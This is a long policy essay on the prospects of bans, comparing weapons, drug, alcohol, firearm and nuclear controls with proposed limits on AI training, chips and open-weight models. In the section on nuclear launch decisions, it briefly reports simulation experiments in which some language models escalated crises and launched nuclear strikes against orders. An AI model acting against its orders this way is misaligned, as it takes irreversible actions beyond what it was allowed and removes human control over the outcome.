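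The consensus rule gave Russia and the United States a veto, but the same rule did not prevent the laser protocol in 1995. The difference in military value probably matters more. Governments expected little from blinding lasers, whereas the largest military powers are investing heavily in AI for war. Armies have also begun to use some autonomous weapons, so a ban would increasingly require them to give up weapons they already rely on.

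Supporters of binding rules could negotiate a separate treaty without the states that object, as governments did for landmines in 1997. That would avoid the veto and might eventually stigmatize the weapons. But Crootof argues that it's hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out.

### Is there an AI equivalent of the dazzler?

Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible. Armies also use AI to schedule repairs and sort images, so a total ban would be about as workable as a promise in the late 1800s to fight without industry. Scharre and Lamberth see more hope for bans on particular uses.

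The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as systems whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). If states adopted only the ban on targeting people, they could still let machines shoot down missiles and attack soldiers with drones if a person approved each strike.

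How much an army would lose by requiring human approval depends on whether the person giving it can stay in contact with the drone. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, and 60 would hit their targets without interference. If the enemy jams the radio link, drones that need approval fail, while autonomous ones carry on.

| Share of links jammed | Hits with autonomous drones | Hits with human approval | Hits lost by keeping the ban |
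|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 10% | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 70% | 60 | 18 | 42 |

With little jamming, weapons that need human approval work nearly as well as those that don't, and the ban resembles the one on blinding lasers. With heavy jamming, the ban is more like the rule that submarines had to surface and give a warning, because it takes away the weapon's main advantage. The enemy can also increase the disadvantage of complying. Britain did this when it armed its merchant ships, and a state whose enemy needed working radio links would have a strong reason to jam them. Better communications could reduce the problem, but an army can't count on having them in a major war.

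Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small antipersonnel drones could adopt a simpler rule and prohibit all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. Other states could then detect a breach without examining any software. But this rule would be much harder to accept, because armies would also have to give up the drones that people steer, which are cheap and have become very important in Ukraine.

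A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons looks more promising. Militaries could still use AI to detect attacks and plan responses, as long as a person made the final decision. Governments also have selfish reasons to want this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments in which language models played national leaders or controlled weapons in simulated crises. Some models escalated suddenly, and in one study some launched nuclear strikes against orders. The experiments used older models in artificial settings, but they illustrate why a state might not want to let AI make this decision even if its rivals did.

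In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. States seem to give up little military value by keeping to this, although a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might still want automatic retaliation. The greater weakness is that rivals probably could not tell whether a state was complying.

Superintelligence is much harder to fit into this model. If a government expects it to bring lasting military dominance, no permitted system will seem like a near equivalent. In that case the closest comparison is nuclear weapons, which the leading powers have kept. But the value of superintelligence also depends on whether its owner can control it. A general would not want even a very powerful weapon if he thought it was as likely to attack his own army as the enemy's. The prospects for a ban on superintelligence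 therefore depend partly on what governments come to believe about the risk of losing control.

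## Goods that many people want and many can make: alcohol, drugs and firearms

Only a few governments had to refrain from using poison gas for the ban on it to survive the Second World War. A ban on alcohol or heroin has to change the behavior of millions of buyers and of anyone who might sell to them. Its success therefore depends heavily on ease of entry, meaning how cheaply, quickly and secretly a new producer can start making the banned good. When the police close an illegal distillery, its customers still want to drink. The shortage raises the price, which draws someone else into the business.

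### How enforcement changes the price

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) analyzes the economics of this process, with drugs as the main example. It assumes that many sellers compete, so new ones enter whenever the price is above the cost of supplying the good, until the price falls back to that cost. For an illegal good, the cost includes what sellers spend on hiding and what they lose when the police catch them.

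Let c be the cost of supplying one unit legally, A the extra cost of evading the police, p the chance of being caught and F the penalty per unit. If the police also confiscate the goods of the sellers they catch, only a fraction 1 − p of the goods reaches buyers, and those sales have to cover all the costs. The price is therefore

(c + A + pF)/(1 − p).

Suppose that a bottle of whiskey costs $10 to supply legally. Under a ban, evasion adds $4, the police catch 10 percent of sellers, and the penalty is $40 a bottle, which averages $4 across all sellers. The price is then (10 + 4 + 4)/0.9, or $20, twice the legal price. A seller who escapes makes $6 a bottle and one who gets caught loses $54, so on average they break even. Harsher penalties make the trade more lucrative for the people who are best at avoiding them. If the penalty rose to $130 and nothing else changed, the price would rise to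 $30 and a seller who escaped would make $16 a bottle.

The effect on consumption depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to the price. With an elasticity of −0.5, a 1 percent price increase reduces purchases by about 0.5 percent. If the elasticity stays constant, doubling the price multiplies purchases by 2 to the power of −0.5, or 0.71. Buyers get 71 percent as much as before but pay twice as much for each unit, so sellers' revenue rises to 141 percent of its old level. If buyers are more sensitive to the price, revenue falls:

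| Price compared with before the ban | Quantity (elasticity −0.5) | Revenue (elasticity −0.5) | Quantity (elasticity −1.5) | Revenue (elasticity −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 71% | 141% | 35% | 71% |
| 4 times | 50% | 200% | 13% | 50% |
| 100 times | 10% | 1,000% | 0.1% | 10% |

When demand is inelastic (an elasticity between 0 and −1), a stricter ban leads people to put more money and effort into the trade even as customers buy less. In Becker and colleagues' model, little of that money is profit, because competition pushes revenue down to cost, and much of the cost is now evasion and punishment. During American alcohol Prohibition, most legal brewers and distillers left the industry, and companies that were better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. Illegal businesses can't sue a customer or supplier, so those that can enforce deals with threats or violence have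 an advantage.

Penalties on buyers, by contrast, reduce sellers' revenue. If fear of arrest discouraged whiskey drinkers as much as a $10 price increase would, they would also buy 71 percent as much as before. Sellers would still charge $10 a bottle, so their revenue would fall to 71 percent of its previous level.

Becker and colleagues consider −0.5 typical of the estimates for illegal drugs, but they warn that none of these estimates is reliable, because data on illegal prices and sales are scarce. A few studies have found larger responses. Demand for addictive goods should also respond more over the long run, since a high price discourages people from starting as well as making existing users cut back. A ban could therefore raise sellers' revenue for some years and reduce it later.

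The model also gives a test of whether a ban is worth enforcing. At an elasticity of −0.5, preventing the sale of one more $10 bottle deprives a buyer of something they value at $10 and leads sellers as a group to spend another $10 supplying the rest. Even if policing cost nothing, this would be justified only if the bottle did more than $20 of harm to others. A tax could achieve the same reduction more cheaply. If the ban made illegal whiskey cost $20, a tax of $9.90 would let legal firms undercut smugglers by selling at $19.90, and the government would collect the tax. This assumes that the police would pursue untaxed whiskey as effectively as banned whiskey, and that legalization would not greatly increase demand.

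The argument for taxing a good is strong when its harm grows roughly in proportion to its use, but a tax is useless if even a few sales would be a disaster.

### American Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933, the US Constitution prohibited making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Nobody has good data on how much people drank in those years, so economists estimate it from the harm that drinking causes. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* uses statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. It estimates that consumption fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to between 60 and 70 percent of that level over the next several years. We should expect roughly this pattern if illegal suppliers needed time to set up but then faced no great obstacle.

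When Prohibition ended, alcohol consumption hardly changed at first, and it took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. The law may have almost stopped restraining anyone by the time it was repealed. But repeal came during the Great Depression, when people had little money for drink, and some may have lost the habit while alcohol was illegal. If either of these kept consumption low, the small change at repeal understates how much Prohibition had reduced drinking.

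Other estimates of the effect are smaller. The economists Dills and Miron concluded that constitutional Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, by about 10 to 20 percent. These deaths had already fallen before 1920, partly perhaps because of earlier federal restrictions on alcohol, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate Prohibition's effect. Cirrhosis also takes years to develop, and deaths from it are a poor measure of moderate drinking. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) finds that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. Miron suggests that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that evading the law was so cheap that prices didn't rise much.

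The evidence on spending fits badly with this last suggestion. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that considers Prohibition a failure, reports that Americans spent more on alcohol each year during Prohibition than before it. If they drank a third less and still spent more, prices must have risen a lot, unless inflation and population growth account for the extra spending. The economic model predicts higher spending on a smaller quantity when demand is inelastic.

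Prohibition probably reduced drinking, especially in its first years, but these studies don't show by how much. Even by the most favorable estimate, Americans still drank well over half as much as before once the illegal trade was established.

### The drug conventions

Three United Nations treaties, from 1961, 1971 and 1988, underlie worldwide drug prohibition, and almost every country has joined them. They limit the drugs they cover to medical and scientific purposes and require members to make trafficking a crime. The drugs are dual-use goods, since hospitals need morphine and traffickers can sell closely related chemicals on the street. The treaties therefore ban most uses and allow the rest under license.

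The drug market remains large despite near-universal treaty membership. An estimated 331 million people used a drug in 2024, 34 percent more than in 2014, according to the *List of findings* from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Population growth explains part of the increase, but the share of people using drugs also rose, by 20 percent. About 256 million people used cannabis, which some countries and American states have legalized, so not all of the 331 million were buying from criminals.

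Cocaine has grown fastest among the older plant-based drugs. UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture* reports that illegal producers made about 4,100 metric tons of it in 2024, more than four times as much as in 2014. They used almost three times as much land, so each hectare must also have yielded considerably more cocaine. Destroying a given area of coca therefore removes more cocaine than it used to, but growers need less land to replace each lost ton.

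Producers of synthetic drugs don't need farmland. Cyprus Mail (2026) reports a UN estimate, based on seizures, that methamphetamine production is growing by 13 percent a year, which would double it in less than six years. Traffickers can also sell new chemicals that imitate banned drugs. UNODC (2026) counted 755 such substances on the world market in 2024, including 118 identified for the first time. A government that bans drugs by name has to keep adding to its list because sellers can switch to substances that aren't on it yet.

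Governments have actively enforced drug laws. About 5.9 million people came into formal contact with the criminal justice system over drug offenses in 2024, roughly two-thirds of them for using or possessing drugs. In theory, penalizing users can reduce consumption without enriching sellers, but drug use continued to grow even as millions of people were penalized.

In *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026), the International Drug Policy Consortium, a network that campaigns for drug law reform, treats figures like these as proof of failure. That is fair by the standard governments set themselves. In 1998 they agreed at the UN to eliminate or significantly reduce the illegal growing of coca, cannabis and opium poppy by 2008, but coca now covers far more land than it did then.

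Growth in drug use over time doesn't show whether prohibition reduces it. The number of users could have grown because incomes rose or traffickers became more efficient, and there might have been many more users without the ban. About 6.2 percent of people aged 15 to 64 used an illegal drug in 2024, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). Far more people use alcohol and tobacco, which are legal almost everywhere. This is only weak evidence that prohibition reduces use, since governments may have left those two drugs legal because so many people already used them.

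A ban can keep millions of people from using a drug and still leave a large, violent market for those who still use it. People who say that drug prohibition failed may mean that it did not eliminate drugs, that it did not reduce use, or that it did more harm than good. The first is obviously true, and the second is probably false for at least some drugs. The third depends on how we weigh addiction against prison, corruption and violence.

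### The Afghan opium ban

Afghanistan's recent ban on growing opium poppies is an unusually strong test of whether a determined government can suppress such a trade. Few bans on any popular good have cut production so much so quickly. The country supplied about 80 percent of the world's illegal opium, the raw material for heroin, when its Taliban rulers imposed the ban in April 2022. The area under poppy fell from 232,000 hectares that year to less than 13,000 in each of the next three years, and opium output fell from 6,200 tons in 2022 to 296 tons in 2025.

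Afghan opium production partly recovered in 2026. Farmers planted more than 43,000 hectares of poppy and produced just under 1,500 tons of opium, according to Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026). Some hid small plots in cereal fields or behind compound walls. Others staggered their planting so that inspectors would not find the whole crop at once. The authorities say they destroyed 22,000 hectares of poppy that year. Output is still about three-quarters lower than before the ban, and UNODC considers it too early to tell whether the increase will last.

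Afghanistan's opium ban raised the reward for breaking it. Opium sold for less than $100 a kilogram before the ban and $500 in 2026. An average hectare yielded about 27 kilograms in 2022, worth less than $2,700 at the pre-ban price, and about 35 kilograms in 2026, worth more than $17,000. Wheat is a poor alternative, since a hectare brought in just over $770 in 2023, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Afghanistan opium poppy cultivation surges despite gov't ban* (2026).

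At these prices, the whole 2026 harvest would be worth about $750 million. A harvest of 6,200 tons, four times as large, would have been worth less than $620 million at the old price. The comparison is rough because prices vary between regions, but it illustrates how a ban can reduce the volume of a trade while raising its total value.

Farmers who kept to the ban did not share in this. UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) estimates that farmers' income from opium fell by 48 percent in one year, to $134 million. Some farmers resisted violently when the authorities destroyed crops, and people died in the northeast. *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026) draws on interviews with farmers who described debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops. These farmers said that nobody had given them a workable alternative to poppy, whereas the ozone treaty's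 fund paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes.

### Where the opium trade went

When a government suppresses one source of a banned good, the activity often moves to another place, product or producer. This is called displacement, and the Afghan ban seems to have caused several kinds of it.

Within Afghanistan, poppy growing moved from the southwest to the northeast, which had about three-quarters of the planted area in 2026. Some growers left the country, including two Afghans interviewed in Bjelica who went to grow poppy in the border regions of Pakistan and Iran. Khattak reports in *After Taliban Opium Ban, New Global Hub Emerges In Afghan Borderlands* that production has surged in both countries. Pakistan's government denies that production is widespread there, according to Ariana News' *Afghanistan opium ban shifts cultivation to Pakistan and Iran, experts warn* (2026). Without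 a reliable survey, it is hard to say how much the fields in these two countries produce.

The best-documented increase was in Myanmar, which became the world's largest producer. Its output roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, to about 1,010 tons. Part of that growth came before the Afghan ban, and the whole increase replaced only about a tenth of what Afghanistan stopped producing. UNODC's *Global Opium Cultivation and Production* puts world output in 2025 at 2,100 tons, more than 70 percent below 2022. If surveys missed much of the new poppy in Pakistan and Iran, the true fall was somewhat smaller. Still, at least for the first three years, these numbers do not fit the common claim that suppressing a drug in one place simply moves it elsewhere.

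The number of people using opiates worldwide has stayed about the same since Afghanistan's opium ban, because traffickers had large stocks to sell. UNODC expected these to last until about the end of 2026, according to KabulNow (2026). The ban's full effect on users may therefore appear only after Afghan production has started to recover.

Some users may switch to synthetic opioids such as fentanyl and nitazenes, which can be much stronger than heroin. Drink and Drugs News' *Global opioid market at a 'turning point', says UNODC* reports the agency's view that the market could shift permanently from poppies to synthetics. Seizures of pharmaceutical opioids were almost 130 percent higher in 2024 than in 2020, but the Afghan ban can explain only part of this, because the comparison starts two years before the ban and more than 99 percent of fentanyl seizures are in North America, where most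 heroin came from Mexico. Still, if a ban led users to replace heroin with something deadlier, it could greatly reduce poppy growing and yet harm public health.

### Firearms

There is no global ban on firearms. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, regulates international sales of conventional weapons, including small arms. A government must refuse an export if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or attacks on civilians. The treaty lets each country decide whether its citizens may own guns. The United States and Russia, two of the largest exporters, have not ratified it.

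A worldwide ban on civilian guns would face many of the same problems as a ban on drugs. It would also face a worse one, because civilians already own hundreds of millions of guns, and a gun can work for decades. Even if production stopped, governments would still have to collect the existing guns. Some people also make guns at home, so controlling factories would not control the whole supply.

National restrictions have a better record. Japan and Britain allow few civilians to own handguns, and both have low rates of gun ownership. The laws may not have caused the low rates, because strict laws are easier to pass where few voters own guns. Australia is a better test because many people there owned the weapons that it restricted after a mass shooting in 1996. The government bought and destroyed about 650,000 of them. Researchers disagree about how much of the later fall in gun deaths the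 law caused, because deaths were already declining. Australia also has no land borders, which makes smuggling harder.

Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, came closest to reversing the spread of a major weapon. Scharre and Lamberth include early firearms among the weapons that rulers have tried to control because the weapons threatened the political order. The shoguns limited gunmaking to smiths they could supervise, and Japanese armies, which had used guns on a huge scale in the 1500s, stopped developing them. The policy was not a complete ban, since villagers kept many guns to hunt and protect their crops. It also depended on an unusually long peace. The shoguns had defeated their domestic rivals and had little to fear from foreign armies until Western warships arrived in the 1850s. Japan then rearmed quickly.

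### How AI compares

A ban on ordinary uses of AI would have a lot in common with Prohibition. Many people and companies want to use AI, many of them every day, and most would see no harm in it. An AI model is also much easier to reproduce than a drug. Every gram of heroin requires more opium, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can use it indefinitely and copy it for almost nothing. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, a ban on it could not count on the supply running out.

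Unlike growing poppies, developing the most advanced models takes an enormous investment and thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies can do it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that training a model costs $1 billion, hiding the project costs another $1 billion, and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding and closing it before it finishes. By the same formula as for whiskey, a developer would need to expect $4 billion from a finished model to make the attempt worthwhile, even without any other penalty. With a million customers, that is $4,000 each, compared with $1,000 without a ban. A service with that many customers would also be very hard to keep secret.

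Someone who steals a finished model and sells copies doesn't have to recover the cost of training, so a copy might cost $10 to supply and $10 more to hide. Even if the police caught half of these sellers and confiscated their copies, the price would only rise to $40. A ban that makes training prohibitively expensive may therefore do almost nothing about models that already exist.

Demand for a banned frontier model might be more sensitive to price than demand for heroin. If legal models could do most of the same work, many customers would refuse to pay several times as much for an illegal one. Businesses, which would probably be among the best customers, also have more to lose than most drug users. A bank or hospital that used a forbidden model would risk fines and lawsuits, and any employee could report it. Penalties on buyers could therefore work better for AI than they have for drugs.

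Displacement would still be a danger. If only some countries banned frontier training, developers could move to the others, much as Afghan growers moved to Pakistan and Iran. They could serve customers worldwide from there without smuggling anything. Poppy growing was slow to move, perhaps because new growers needed land, water and places where the police would leave them alone. A large data center also takes time to build, but a company with money and skilled engineers might need only one government willing to host it.

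A ban on advanced AI would also have different enforcement priorities from a ban on drugs. Becker and colleagues argue that police can reduce drug use more efficiently by pursuing small, weak sellers, since the strongest ones will keep selling anyway. The strongest developers of advanced AI are the most likely to build something catastrophic, so a ban that drove out only their weaker competitors would achieve little.

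The economic case for a ban could be much stronger for AI than for alcohol. If a system had even a small chance of killing millions of people, the expected harm to others would easily be more than twice what its users would pay for it. But the ban would have to be nearly complete, since a single such system might cause a catastrophe.

The market model also leaves out governments that want advanced AI for their armies, which might be the hardest developers to stop. They don't need customers or a profit, and they don't have to hide from their own police. Deterring a major power would take much higher costs than deterring a criminal gang. The practical obstacle for such a government would be getting the chips.

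## Whether a scarce input can be controlled: nuclear material and AI chips

Prohibition was hard to enforce partly because anyone with sugar, yeast and some copper pipe could make strong alcohol. A ban is easier to enforce when every producer needs something that only a few suppliers can provide, because governments can monitor the suppliers instead of every possible producer. Governments have tried to limit nuclear weapons this way for more than half a century, and many proposals for AI bans would apply the same approach to advanced chips.

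For a state or company, ease of entry depends on how much money, time and skill the work takes, how well a newcomer can hide it, and whether it requires inputs that few others can supply. One difficult requirement can be enough to keep most newcomers out. Four activities compare roughly like this:

| | Cost | Time | Skill | Secrecy | Scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling whiskey | Hundreds of dollars | Weeks | Low | Easy | None |
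| Building a first nuclear bomb | Billions of dollars | Often a decade or more | High | Hard | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Training a leading AI model | Billions of dollars | Months, once the data center exists | High | Hard | Many thousands of advanced chips |
| Running a published AI model | Thousands of dollars | Hours | Moderate | Easy | A handful of chips |

Training a leading model resembles building a bomb, while running a model that someone else has published is closer to making whiskey.

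### Why nuclear material is the hard part

A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium can't, because only about 7 of every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235, the kind that sustains the reaction, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. The two kinds behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by only about 1 percent. To separate them, engineers feed uranium gas through thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, a process called enrichment.

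Most power reactors use uranium that is about 4 percent uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 percent. In natural uranium, about 7 of every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4 percent, which leaves 7 in 175, and only about 167 more to reach 90 percent. This count slightly exaggerates how close reactor fuel is to bomb material, but by engineers' measure of effort it is still about three-quarters of the way there. A country with a peaceful enrichment plant therefore already has most of what it needs to make bomb material.

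Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors produce it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, but a state then has to dissolve intensely radioactive fuel and separate the plutonium by remote control.

Designing a bomb is easier than making the nuclear material for it. More than 80 percent of the money for the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, went to the sites that made the uranium and plutonium. Its scientists were so confident in their uranium design that the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima without testing one first. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a workable design in about three years. Keeping designs secret would therefore have stopped few countries for long.

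### How states control it, and who got around the controls

The first plan for controlling nuclear material was far more ambitious than the one states adopted. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Their work is one of 43 reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), all of which draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

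The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets countries run their own reactors and enrichment plants. Members without nuclear weapons accept international inspections of their nuclear material, and members may export such material, or equipment to make it, only if inspectors can track the material. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The group's members agree on what they will sell and on what conditions. In 1992 the group added dual-use equipment, such as precision machine tools, to its controls because inspectors had found that Iraq, an NPT member, was secretly trying to enrich uranium.

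Far fewer states have built nuclear weapons than forecasters in the 1960s expected. When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, five states had tested the bomb and Israel had probably built one. Only four more have built it since: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states today.

Most of the states that got around the controls had help from a supplier or stole from one. Israel extracted plutonium from a reactor that France helped build. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch company in the 1970s, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European firms. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea also made plutonium in its own reactor while a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty,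 then left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Centrifuges also made enrichment easier to hide. They use roughly 50 times less electricity than the method used in early American plants, and they fit in much smaller buildings. Suppliers responded by restricting special metals and parts. This large gain in efficiency weakened control over nuclear material but did not end it. However, the change took decades, and a bomb still needs kilograms of material.

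Scarcity only partly explains why so few states have nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan could have made bomb material and chose not to build weapons, partly because the United States promised to defend them. The controls probably mattered most for poorer states that wanted the bomb and had to buy or steal what they couldn't make.

Nuclear controls are under strain in 2026. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors could not confirm afterwards where the uranium was. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Still, no new state has tested a nuclear weapon in 20 years.

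### Where AI chips come from

The supply of advanced AI chips is at least as concentrated as the supply of enrichment equipment. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and Google and a few other companies design their own. TSMC manufactures most of the leading designs in Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML can make the machines TSMC uses to print the chips' extremely small circuits. The chips also need specialized memory, and nearly all of it comes from three companies in South Korea and the United States. To build this whole supply chain at home, a government would have to match several of the world's most skilled companies.

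Large AI systems are also hard to build cheaply or secretly. By 2025, the leading machines contained more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

Relatively few organizations own this computing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. A limit on training that these five firms followed would cover most of the world's capacity. But by early 2026 the total equaled the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a leading chip in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The remaining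 29 percent would be enough for more than 4,000 projects, each with the computing power of 1,000 H100s.

The stock is also growing quickly. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the chips sold in one quarter three years from now would have about 16 times the computing power of today's quarterly sales. Governments would have more chips to find each year they waited.

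### What export controls have achieved

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. It has since changed them several times, including to allow sales of the H200, a fairly powerful Nvidia chip. According to reports cited by TIME, Chinese customs officials initially blocked imports of the H200.

China has struggled to replace the chips it can't buy. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. The think tank IFP, which advocates tighter controls, attributes the shortage to restrictions on chipmaking equipment. That is plausible, because China would have much less trouble making its own chips if it could buy the best equipment.

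Smugglers have got many chips past the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3 percent of the world's. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

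Other evidence suggests a large trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Fortune (2026) reports that American prosecutors have brought several cases, including one over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme, though charges do not prove guilt.

Whether this counts as failure depends on how many chips a forbidden project needs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to come close to their American rivals. But a project that needed only 1,000 chips would use less than 0.2 percent of the estimated illegal supply.

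These controls are harder to enforce than a global ban would be in one respect, because China does not forbid the sale of smuggled chips. If China joined a ban, its police would look for those chips too. But the controls are easier to enforce in two other respects. Chip makers have lost only part of their market, since American companies can still buy as many chips as they like. Chinese companies also have less need to smuggle chips, because they can usually rent them legally in foreign data centers.

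### How many chips a forbidden project needs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes

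10^24 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds,

or about 79 years on one chip. A thousand chips would finish in about a month, but 16 chips would need about five years. If nobody could secretly gather 1,000 chips, a hidden run of this size would be very slow.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If training efficiency triples every year, the same result takes only 1/27 of the computation after three years:

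| Start of the run | FLOP needed | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^24 | 29 days | 5 years |
| In 1 year | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10 days | 20 months |
| In 2 years | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3 days | 7 months |
| In 3 years | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1 day | 2 months |

A developer with 16 chips would finish the run sooner by waiting 18 months for better methods. The run would take five years if it started now, but about 11 months if it started after the wait, so it would finish about two and a half years from now.

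A leading system is much further out of reach. If training one takes 10^26 FLOP, a company with 100,000 chips could do it in a month, but 16 chips would need almost 500 years. Even if efficiency tripled every year, it would be more than five and a half years before 16 chips could train it in a year.

### How fast training is getting cheaper

Tripling is close to several published estimates for large language models, the models behind chatbots. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and a study by Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold. Over three years, these rates would cut the computation needed by factors of about 23, 64 and 27.

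A small developer may gain less than these averages suggest. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. If efficiency at the scale of the 16-chip project improved by only a factor of 1.5 a year, a run started three years from now would take about 18 months instead of two months.

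Progress at the largest companies may have sped up in 2026. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models, a measure of how poorly they predict unseen text, as it stood after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times faster.

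The change may not last. A forum post, *gw's Shortform* (2026), suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up all at once using accumulated research and existing computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that OpenAI's method of measurement may explain the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

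Even if the acceleration is real, it doesn't directly measure how much easier entry has become. A company can lower this number by spending more on computation, which doesn't help a developer with 16 chips. Only the part of the acceleration that comes from better methods could help small developers, and only if they learn about those methods.

The measure also misses later training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining results do not depend on this stage. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. This is a problem for chip controls because a small developer can apply later training to a model that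 someone else has pretrained.

### Models that anyone can already download

Chip controls might stop a developer from training the next leading system, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Developers have regularly published open-weight models since Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline in which every release from February through July 2026 comes from a Chinese company, so an American ban on publishing would not have stopped any of those releases.

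In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with proprietary ones. For each major release, he found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on a common index. Several of the most important releases were roughly two to six months behind. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was 93 days behind.

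Other measurements suggest a somewhat longer delay. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate. Companies may also have more capable models that they haven't released.

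If China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, a delay of a few months is surprisingly short. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the behavior of American models, and a country's total computing power doesn't show how much one company can devote to a single training run. Even so, the short delay suggests that a skilled developer can stay fairly close behind with far fewer chips.

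The timing of a ban therefore matters a lot. Suppose a company trains the first model capable of some dangerous task, and open-weight developers take six months to match it. If states agree to stop all such training four months after the first model, the capability may stay with a few companies, but if they agree after eight months, anyone can already download a model that has it.

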